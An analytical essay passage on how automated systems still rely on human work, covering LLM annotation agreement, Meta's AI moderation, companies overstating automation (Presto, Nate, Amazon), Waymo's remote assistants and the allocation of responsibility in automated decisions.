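Labelling is a good place to test whether models can match people's skill, though skill may not be the only reason people are needed. Researchers now often ask language models to label cases or grade other models' output, then compare the results with people's. In three projects, models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) used models to record what research papers report about their annotators. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used one to label records of AI agents doing science, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used one to choose the better of two AI-written research reports.

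| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Recording facts about annotators | 79.2% | 79.9% (best model) |
| Labelling 25 records of AI agents' work | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Choosing the better report, 50 human judgements | 58% | 68% |

A score of 68% may be close to the highest possible, even though it looks poor. If each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time, two experts will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs, as they did here. A grader that was always right would then agree with any one expert only 70% of the time. The sample is too small to establish that this grader was nearly perfect, because the plausible range for its score ran from 54% to 80%. The calculation also assumes that experts make mistakes independently. If they share a mistake and the grader makes it too, the mistake raises the grader's score.

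In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and 13 language models labelled the same texts under the same written instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the researchers' average alpha was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that people also disagreed about.

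The three researchers were doctoral students who had no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would set a higher standard. The results also depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers rewrote one study's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their own alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

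#### A test for replacing an annotator

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a formal test of whether a model can replace an annotator. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how agreement changes. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, agreement falls by no more than a set margin. The default margin lets disagreement grow by a tenth. If agreement among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04, to 0.56.

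The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every kind. Models passed in 71 of the 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 95 when each used the prompting method that suited it best. Many of the 18 were small, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement rose when the model replaced a person. On a dataset about loneliness, however, agreement among people was 0.90, and including any of the models reduced it to 0.61 or less.

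The correct answers for one set of photographs were known independently, so the researchers could check the test's results against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on a clear-cut task.

People still make several of the decisions behind a pass. They choose the margin. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the test, ties this margin to how much cheaper the model is. People also decide whose labels to compare the model with. In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the larger group passed easily without representing the smaller one. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group when that matters,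 so somebody must decide which groups count. When annotators agree little more often than they would by chance, even random answers can pass, so the researchers advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

#### Cost, and where models fall short

Using a language model instead of human annotators can save a lot of money. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected comments from German political parties' TikTok accounts and looked for hostility towards immigrants. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, after another model had filtered out irrelevant ones for about $6. Paid annotators labelled 3,800 for $316. Small models trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on the human labels when tested on a separate set of comments labelled by people.

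That advantage depended on splitting the task into two questions. The researchers asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of comments hostile when the questions were combined and 21.8% when they were separate, compared with 21.7% in the human test set. Human annotators had also struggled with a single question in an early trial, where their kappa was only 0.175. In this project, people supplied the definition and the test, and the model did nearly all the labelling.

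*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as graders. Where studies compared the grader with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks. A hospital therefore can't assume that a grader that did well on one task will do well on another. Graders can also favour the first answer in a pair, longer answers or the output of related models.

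Neither people nor models can label some kinds of data reliably. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of language that expresses approval or disapproval, found neither human nor LLM labels reliable enough to train a classifier. The human annotators were not native speakers of English, and the guidelines did not say whether to count implied opinions, so better preparation might have helped.

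On many tasks, though far from all, the best models now match the annotators researchers usually hire. People's skill at labelling therefore doesn't show that machine-learning systems will continue to depend on them, because later models may succeed where today's fail.

### Software that decides when to retrain

Software can also choose when to update a model. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, built a program that learns this from experience. Its underlying model predicts which flights will arrive more than 15 minutes late. After each batch of 200 flights, the program looks at measures of drift and recent performance, and either waits or makes a small update. It then receives a reward:

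reward = change in performance − weighted running time − penalty for updating + bonus for waiting when drift is low

The program learns which choice tends to bring a higher reward in each situation. It updated the model after 1.6% of batches, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and spent 88% less time on updates. The average F1 score was also higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.17.

These gains are weaker than they sound. The total time saved was about two seconds, because each update was a minor adjustment to a simple model. The flight model was barely better than guessing under every policy. About 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late would have given an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than any policy achieved. The experiment also replayed old records instead of running live.

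A more informative comparison in the study is between two ways of measuring the performance term. When the term rewarded improvements in F1, the program made about 8 updates. When it rewarded improvements in accuracy, the program made about 169, and its F1 score fell from 0.23 to 0.18. Most flights are punctual, so accuracy mainly reflects how well the model handles those, while F1 puts more weight on the late ones. The program made every decision about timing, but the researchers chose between two sensible-sounding measures, and their choice changed the number of updates about twentyfold.

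### Meta's shift from human reviewers to language models

Meta is replacing human judgement on a much larger scale. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. The Financial Times later reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), AI should handle nine in ten tasks for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the shift to 2025, although Meta still described its use of these systems as experimental in March 2026. The Financial Times's sources said the change would save billions of dollars. Meta disputes that savings are the motive and cites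 quality instead.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the work that its experts will keep:

- writing the policies
- designing, training and evaluating the AI systems
- measuring how the systems perform
- making the most complex and serious decisions, such as final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

Most of the work on the list is maintenance, with a small amount of review for the most serious cases. Software could take on nine in ten reviews without changing who writes the rules, so the list is consistent with the newspaper's figures.

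It is less clear whether the remaining staff can do the work on that list. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. They said the systems misread nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One insider in The Decoder's account thought such a fast change had too little oversight. The employees were anonymous and may have feared for their jobs, but they were in a position to see the errors.

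Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the accounts of these internal tests do not explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in major languages and 10 in smaller ones. If AI makes 67 and 20 respectively, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the smaller languages. Someone at Meta has to decide whether that is acceptable.

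Outside evidence does not settle the matter. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These counts include only the cases the group managed to document, and they do not show that each decision was wrong or that AI made it.

There are good reasons to want fewer human reviewers. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) mentions sparing people the psychological harm of the work, giving users better explanations and improving moderation in less common languages. It also lists risks, including bias, misreading of sarcasm and coded language, and uncertainty about how the systems would behave in a crisis. The Board is now studying, among other things, which cases companies should pass to a person.

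Meta tests each new system against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers, so those reviewers still decide what counts as a correct answer. They presumably gained their experience by reviewing ordinary posts. If software takes over that work, Meta will need another way to train their successors. Bainbridge described the same problem in a different setting.

### Does automation only move the decision?

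Sceptics can reply that automation only moves human decisions somewhere else. Someone still has to set an automatic monitor's alarm limit, an automatic grader's instructions and the reward for Valli V and Ji's program, or tell another program what to aim for when it sets them.

Automating a decision requires further human decisions, but this regress ends after a few steps because each step replaces many settings with a few more general ones. Suppose the example bank monitors 32 features, each with its own alarm limit. A program could set all 32 limits from the cost of investigating a false alarm and the cost of an unnoticed fault. The cost of an unnoticed fault depends largely on the cost of a missed fraud, which also helps determine the threshold, the size of the audit and the interval between updates. A few judgements about fraud, staff time and stranded customers could therefore determine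 dozens of technical choices.

Somebody might then ask why the bank should care about stranded customers at all. No further calculation on the bank's records can answer that. The chain of questions ends with a purpose that somebody with authority over the bank adopts or that the law imposes.

An automated decision can also rest on a default that nobody examines. Omar and colleagues chose the 10% margin for their test because it worked well in simulations. A hospital labelling symptoms and a company labelling advertisements may both keep that margin, although a wrong label does more harm in the hospital. The hospital would then be using a margin that people chose without considering patients.

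The decisions left to people may take few hours, but they affect a great many cases. At the example bank, setting the cost of a false alarm at 30 instead of 10 releases 300 payments a day that the system would otherwise stop.

The work left to people also takes more than filling in a form once. People change their criteria as they see more outputs, and the flight experiment shows that a reasonable goal can have unexpected results, so whoever sets a goal has to check what the system does with it. Software can reduce this work. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people label a small random sample and then focus on texts where several models disagree, since those are most likely to expose a gap in the instructions. A team could review a few hundred texts this way and leave the rest to the models.

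### Learning the cost ratio from past choices

A more ambitious system would infer the cost ratio from people's past decisions instead of asking someone for it. Suppose the bank's investigators have always stopped payments with a fraud risk above 5% and approved the rest. By the threshold formula, they have acted as if a missed fraud were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The system can then apply that ratio to every new payment.

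A serious objection to the premise that costs are not in the data is that the records of past decisions contain them. According to heise, Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Such a model can learn how reviewers weighed free expression against harm, even if nobody ever wrote that down.

Inferring how bad each kind of error is from past choices goes wrong if those choices were biased. Suppose a bank's investigators stopped customers from one district when the risk of fraud reached 5%, and everyone else at 13%. These thresholds imply that a missed fraud is 19 times as bad as a false alarm for customers from the district, but just under seven times as bad for the others. The system would therefore give wrongly stopping someone from the district only about a third as much weight as wrongly stopping anyone else, and it would continue to treat the district's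 customers worse.

The investigators' choices alone do not show why they behaved this way. They may have cared less about these customers, or they may have cared equally about everyone but overestimated the risk in that district, so that a payment with a true risk of 5% looked to them like 13%. Both explanations would produce identical records. In the second case, the system would treat a factual error as a preference and preserve it, even though its own risk estimates were accurate. More records of the same kind would not separate the two explanations, so somebody has to ask the investigators or supply an assumption about how they err.

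Copying past decisions can also fail when circumstances change. If shops stop taking cash, a blocked card can leave a customer unable to buy food, so false alarms do more harm than they did when the investigators made their choices. A system that copied the old ratio would then stop too many payments. A system that had learned the reasons behind the ratio might adjust by itself, but it would also have to identify which past choices were exceptional. For example, a model trained on Meta's decisions from late 2023 could learn the emergency thresholds as the company's normal policy.

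A capable system might overcome many of these difficulties. It could detect the disparity between districts, generate an explanation for a manager and prompt the manager to say whether the bank intended the disparity. It might also predict the manager's answer correctly, but that prediction would not be the bank's decision, because the manager can reflect on the old pattern and reject it, as people often do when they see their biases laid out.

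The bank could also authorise the system to set the ratio itself within agreed limits. That would still be a human decision, and the bank could reverse it as long as somebody understood what the system was doing. People could even give up that control altogether, and the system would keep running. Someone therefore has to supply the purposes only as long as the system is supposed to serve purposes that people can still revise.

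## Autonomy: how systems that depend on people are described

Companies often describe a deployed system as autonomous while people still work on it. Whether the description is accurate depends on which of three things "autonomous" means:

- **Autonomy over cases:** no person acts on the single case.
- **Autonomy over time:** the system needs no human work for a stated period, such as a day or a year.
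- **Autonomy over goals:** no person decides what the system is for or how bad each kind of error is.

A system can be autonomous over cases without being autonomous over time or goals. When the example bank flags 400 of its 10,000 daily payments, software alone decides the other 9,600, so the system is autonomous over 96% of cases. It isn't autonomous over time, because engineers retrain the model about once a month, or over goals, because a manager decides what a false alarm costs. A thermostat is also autonomous over time, since it can control a boiler for years without attention, but it isn't autonomous over goals, because a person chose the temperature.

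Whether a system handles cases alone also depends on what counts as a case. A driverless taxi may make every braking decision alone but have a person's help with part of a trip.

### When people do the advertised task

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a product that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found this claim false.

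The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the first version of Presto's own technology worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text. A remote worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and software read a confirmation aloud. People entered every order in this version, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023.

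Presto had also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but these counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If restaurant staff stepped in on 5 of 100 orders while remote workers entered all 100, the reported rate would be 95%, even though people handled every order. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that investors did not know the AI was doing "NONE of the work". That August, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*, Presto still claimed to take more than 95% of orders without any human intervention.

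The company corrected the record in stages between October and December 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. It first acknowledged the remote workers, then said that they were needed for over 70% of orders. A month later it said that this figure came from the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that most others needed the workers for every order. In January 2025 Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but imposed no fine, citing the company's finances and cooperation, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). Presto also introduced a version called Pure AI, which passes an order to restaurant staff only when the software cannot complete it, according to Verdict Foodservice.

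#### The charges against Nate's founder

US authorities allege a similar arrangement at Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retail website with one tap. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors the app worked "without human intervention". Prosecutors say hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

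According to the SEC's parallel civil complaint (2025), an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved, and Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time, and that in June 2021 an employee told Saniger the automation rate was "essentially zero". Engineers allegedly stood by during demonstrations to complete test purchases by hand, and had a list of potential investors whose later orders they should process promptly.

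In autumn 2021 Nate began to use bots, simpler programs that work only on the websites they were set up for. The news site The Information reported in 2022 that people had handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*. That range is consistent with the SEC's account, since Nate only started using bots late in the year.

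Saniger allegedly responded to the news report by saying that Nate relied on "humans-in-the-loop", a standard term in the field, only for payment risk, labelling, training and certain unusual purchases. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes this reply. People commonly do each of these jobs in automated systems. If the allegations are true, the term made the contractors sound like a minor support team when they were doing nearly all the work.

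Nate raised more than $40 million and closed in January 2023. The charges against Saniger followed in April 2025. In June 2026 both cases were at an early stage, and the criminal court had scheduled a hearing for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case about false AI claims to head towards trial rather than a settlement, so it could clarify how far a company may describe human work as automation.

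### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

The facts are harder to establish for Amazon's Just Walk Out system, which lets customers take goods from a shop without stopping at a till. Cameras and shelf sensors record what each customer takes, and Amazon charges the customer after they leave. In April 2024 The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that in 2022 they had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon's internal target was reportedly 50 reviews per 1,000 sales.

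Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said that software generated the receipts and that nobody watched shoppers live to produce them. Its staff mainly labelled video to improve the models and checked a small minority of visits where the software was unsure. Amazon removed the system from its larger US grocery shops that month, but kept it in smaller shops and continued to sell it to other businesses.

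The two accounts disagree about the number of reviews, and perhaps also about what counts as one. Labeling last week's video to train the next model does not affect any customer's bill, whereas correcting a receipt before Amazon charges the customer is part of the checkout process. If The Information counted both kinds of work and Amazon counted only the second, both could have reported their figures honestly. Amazon could have settled the matter by publishing the share of receipts that people checked before payment and the share they changed.

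### Waymo's remote assistance staff

Waymo runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis. Its software steers and brakes but can send questions to remote staff. In February 2026, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee that some of these workers were in the Philippines. He said their role was strictly advisory but could not say how many were abroad, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026).

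Waymo gave more detail in a letter of 17 February to Senator Edward Markey, whose office published it with other companies' replies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

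The letter says that Waymo's assistants do not watch cars continuously and cannot drive them. It adds that one tool lets the specialist team move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation.

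#### How often they help

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number of requests would be misleading, because the software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. Publishing the number of answered requests separately would address that problem, so the argument doesn't justify withholding both numbers.

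Markey's report argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy. But Human Progress, in *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, takes the staffing figures as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

The staffing figures support only part of that reading, because they rule out constant remote control but are compatible with either rare or frequent help. Seventy people cannot drive 3,000 cars, but 70 people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the company's weekly rides at over 400,000, which leaves up to 1.8 minutes of staff time for each. If an answer takes ten seconds, the team could answer about ten questions per ride. The true number is probably much lower, since staff have other duties and wait between requests.

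#### Whether their answers determine the result

Waymo describes the assistants' input as advice that the software can reject. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, the software accepted a wrong answer. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Nobody was hit. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

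The assistant's answer removed the car's reason for waiting, so in this case a person helped determine what the car did. Markey asks in his report whether the assistant held an American driving licence, which overseas staff don't need. The assistant was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is unlikely to explain the bad advice. One incident isn't enough to establish how often the software follows bad advice, and Waymo has not published how much advice the software rejects.

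### Hidden work and ordinary upkeep

These cases involve two kinds of human work. In hidden performance, a person does the task for a particular customer but the company credits the machine, as when Presto's remote workers entered orders. Upkeep, such as retraining a model, repairing a sensor or charging a battery, keeps the system able to do the task itself.

Waymo's cars need a lot of upkeep. Each depot has about 70 workers, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which draws on an interview with one contractor. They park and charge the cars, collect data, fix faults and clean up after passengers, but none of them drives passengers. The remote assistants are harder to classify because they do some upkeep, such as checking whether a passenger has left rubbish on the seat, and some of the work of driving, such as judging whether a school bus is loading children.

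Critics of automation argue that companies benefit from blurring the distinction between work done by people and work done by software. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri use "ghost work" to mean paid work that websites and apps present as the output of software. They argue that automation keeps creating such work, because each advance leaves new tasks that software can't yet do. In *Heteromation* (2017), Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi examine computer systems that depend on people's work while paying them little or nothing for the value they create.

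In both accounts, the description affects the workers. Customers and investors who believe software does a job have no reason to ask what the people doing it earn or, as with annotators, what conditions they work in. The description also affects who takes the blame. If a company says its car drives itself, the public may see the school-bus incident as a software fault, even though a worker's judgement, that worker's training and the design of the question all contributed.

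Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, applies this view to Waymo and describes an invisible economy of people who update, clean and recover the cars. He concludes that such cars are not autonomous, and reports that Cruise, a former competitor, had 1.5 workers per taxi who stepped in every few kilometres. The Cruise figure is second-hand and can't be compared directly with Waymo's 70, which counts only the remote assistants on duty at one moment.

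#### Lifts and power grids

One objection to Guillaud's conclusion is that if any dependence on people made a machine non-autonomous, no machine would be autonomous. Lifts need mechanics and inspectors, and power grids need engineers at all hours, but people don't call either of them manual.

Lifts once had attendants who worked the controls. When push buttons replaced the attendants, people called the new lifts automatic, meaning that no person operated the lift on a given ride. The word was accurate even though mechanics still serviced them. By the same standard, a taxi can be driverless even if someone cleans it every night.

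Power grids are a weaker example. Automatic equipment corrects many disturbances within seconds, but control room staff also make decisions throughout the day. People don't call the grid manual and rarely call it autonomous, and grid companies don't raise money by claiming to operate without staff.

The objection refutes the argument that a system that needs people cannot be autonomous, but it does not address the complaint about concealment. A lift company lists its mechanics in the contract and charges for them, whereas Presto told investors that it had no human order takers.

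### If everyone stopped work

One way to measure a system's dependence on people is by how long it would keep its performance if they stopped working. This test is more informative when only one group stops at a time. The rows for lifts and grids are rough judgements, and those for Presto and Nate are inferred from the SEC's descriptions of their operations.

| System | Who stops | What happens | How soon |
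|---|---|---|---|
| Presto Voice, first version | Remote order takers | Orders fail unless restaurant staff take over | The next order |
| Nate in early 2021, as alleged | Contractors | Purchases pile up | The next purchase |
| Example bank | Investigators | Daily losses rise from 5,100 to 20,000 | The same day |
| Example bank | Engineers | Daily losses rise by a further 10 each day | Months or years |
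| Waymo | Remote assistants | Some cars wait or pull over | Minutes in a bad hour, otherwise unknown |
| Waymo | Depot staff | Batteries run down | About a day |
| Power grid | Control-room staff | The risk of blackouts grows | Hours or days |
| Lift | Mechanics | Faults go unrepaired | Weeks or months |

The bank's figures are based on approving all 400 flagged payments when nobody can check them, and on a cost of 10 per false alarm. Under these assumptions, the investigators' absence immediately costs an extra 14,900 a day. If the model is not updated, its daily cost rises by 10 each day, so it would take about four years to reach the same level, unless criminals changed their methods sooner. The bank therefore depends on its investigators much as Presto depended on its order takers, and on its engineers more as a building depends on its lift mechanics.

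Waymo's depot staff show why the groups need separate rows. The cars average about 190 miles a day each, so most would stop within a day or two without charging. An ordinary taxi would also stop without fuel, so a car's need for charging is not evidence about who drives it.

In October 2021, a disaster in the Philippines left the shopping app Nate with a backlog of purchases, according to the indictment, as quoted by PhilSTAR Life. An app that completed purchases with software would not have had this backlog. Combs (2025) reports in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* that Nate also used workers in Romania.

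#### The San Francisco blackout

The other event took place on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's staff kept working, but the cars sent requests faster than the staff could handle. Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

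Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to move it. Waymo notes that heavy traffic and other drivers, rather than traffic lights, caused some of the stops, so counting them all overstates the effect of slow answers. The filing does not separate the stops by cause.

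The blackout shows that Waymo's service could come to depend on remote staff within an hour when many traffic lights fail at once. It does not show that the cars became dangerous without those staff. Waymo explained in its letter to Markey that a car that loses contact can find a place to pull over. A system can remain safe but stop being useful when the people it depends on stop working, so an evaluator should measure safety and usefulness separately.

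Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help with junctions. One maintenance decision now replaces many separate answers, but a person or program must mark the right area at the right time.

The test measures how quickly a system needs people, not how much their work matters. Nobody would notice for weeks if the bank's managers stopped reconsidering the cost of a false alarm, yet that figure changes the treatment of 300 payments a day. The test also doesn't measure whether workers are paid fairly, since ordinary upkeep such as cleaning can be badly paid.

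### What an accurate description would report

An accurate description would let a reader work out which kind of autonomy a system has, and in which cases. Five questions cover most of what the reader needs to know. Waymo's letter is among the more detailed public accounts of such a system, but it covers some of the questions more fully than others.

| Question | What Waymo's letter discloses |
|---|---|
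| What share of cases do people touch? | The number of staff on duty, but not how often they help |
| Do people determine the result? | The software can reject advice, but not how often it does |
| Who sets the thresholds? | Nothing on who decides how unsure the software must be before it sends a request |
| How often does the model change? | Waymo tests every software release, but gives no number of releases |
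| Does published performance belong to the model alone? | It credits the crash record to the "Waymo Driver", its name for the software |

The first two questions need separate answers because a person can handle a case without changing its outcome. Waymo itself told the Commission that, without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that a remote assistant's help was necessary. A company could get a good estimate of how often people determine the outcome by having the software record its provisional answer before the assistant's arrives. It would then calculate the share of cases in which the two answers differ and the car follows the assistant.

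Performance figures are the easiest to misread. If people handle a share s of cases, then

overall accuracy = s × accuracy with people + (1 − s) × accuracy of the model alone

Suppose a voice-ordering company advertises 95% accuracy, and remote workers handle 70% of its orders with 98% accuracy. The model's accuracy on the other 30% is then (0.95 − 0.70 × 0.98) ÷ 0.30, or 88%. Those are probably the easier orders, since the software sends workers the ones it can't complete, so the model's accuracy on all orders would probably be below 88%. A restaurant that bought the software without the workers would not get the advertised accuracy.

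*Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. This figure describes the whole operation rather than the cars alone, because the cars had remote assistance during those miles and Waymo decided where they drove and when to suspend the service.

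The software still likely accounts for most of the difference, because an assistant takes seconds to answer and cannot brake to avoid a collision. The comparison also includes people who drive drunk or recklessly, and Domonoske notes that many safety experts would prefer a stricter standard, such as professional drivers.

The model card, a documentation template that Google researchers proposed in 2019, covers a model's version, intended uses, test results and decision thresholds. It leaves out the share of cases people will handle once the model is in use. The developer often can't know this share, because a bank and a hospital might use the same model with very different staffing. The organisation that runs the system would have to publish that figure.

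Companies can produce such figures when they choose to. Anthropic has published how often users of its coding agent approve permission requests. Presto disclosed its rates of human involvement after the SEC began investigating. Waymo normally treats its data on stopped cars as confidential but voluntarily released the numbers for the blackout.

Waymo also wants rules on wording, and told the Commission that companies whose cars need a driver's constant supervision should not be allowed to call them "self-driving" or "robotaxis". This rule would suit Waymo, whose cars have no driver, but the principle is sound. A passenger who hears "self-driving" should be able to tell whether someone has to watch the road. By the same reasoning, the passenger should be able to learn how often someone in Michigan or the Philippines answers a question about the road.

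## Responsibility: what law and policy ask of the people who run a system

An accurate description of a system tells outsiders which people shape its results. It doesn't settle who should answer for a bad one. A widely held view is that responsibility should follow control, and the argument for it is short:

1. It is unfair to make people answer for a result they had no power to change.
2. People who can change a result can also prevent the next bad one, so making them answer for it does some good.
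3. Responsibility should therefore fall on the people who control the result, in proportion to their control.

Answering for a decision means explaining it, correcting it if necessary and sometimes paying for the damage. Having to do this doesn't mean the decision was a bad one. To have control over a decision, a person needs enough time and information as well as formal permission.

### When several people control the same result

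Suppose the example bank buys its fraud model from a supplier. The supplier, which builds the system, is the provider, and the bank, which uses it, is the deployer. A manager at the bank sets the threshold, and an investigator decides each flagged case.

The system raises 40 false alarms a day if the manager flags only the high score band, and 310 if the manager adds the middle band. Suppose investigators wrongly uphold one false alarm in ten. The bank then wrongly blocks 4 customers a day with the high band alone and 31 with both bands. An investigator has approved each of those 31 blocks, but 27 of them happen only because the manager added the middle band.

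If the investigators had been more careful and upheld only one false alarm in twenty, they would have halved the 31. A better model might have prevented nearly all of them. The manager could have avoided 87% of the harm, the investigators 50% and the supplier perhaps most of it. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so there is no unique way to divide the blame "in proportion to their control".

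Each party can also blame the others. The supplier only provides scores, the manager relies on investigators to catch mistakes, and the investigators rely on a score they cannot inspect. The Police National Database involves even more parties. Cognitec wrote the software, the Home Office buys it, the police chiefs' council ordered the threshold, forces run the searches, and an officer compares the faces.

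A practical solution is to assign responsibility for decisions instead of outcomes. The supplier is responsible for how it tested the model, the manager for the threshold and the investigator for the review. The manager in the example can justify the lower threshold because it also catches 30 more frauds a day. Assigning responsibility this way works only if each important decision has someone responsible for it, and many rules cover only the investigator's review.

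### The moral crumple zone

The person who makes the last decision is often the easiest to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a moral crumple zone by taking the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they had inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline blamed it mainly on human error.

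In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The aircraft tilted so steeply that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

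In the third case, which involves machine learning, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

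The operators in these cases did make mistakes, so the concept doesn't excuse them. It helps explain why they received more blame than their share of control justified. Elish writes about public perceptions, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She picked well-known accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians could not have seen the error on their screens. She infers that operators are more likely to be blamed when news breaks quickly and they appear to have had a chance to act.

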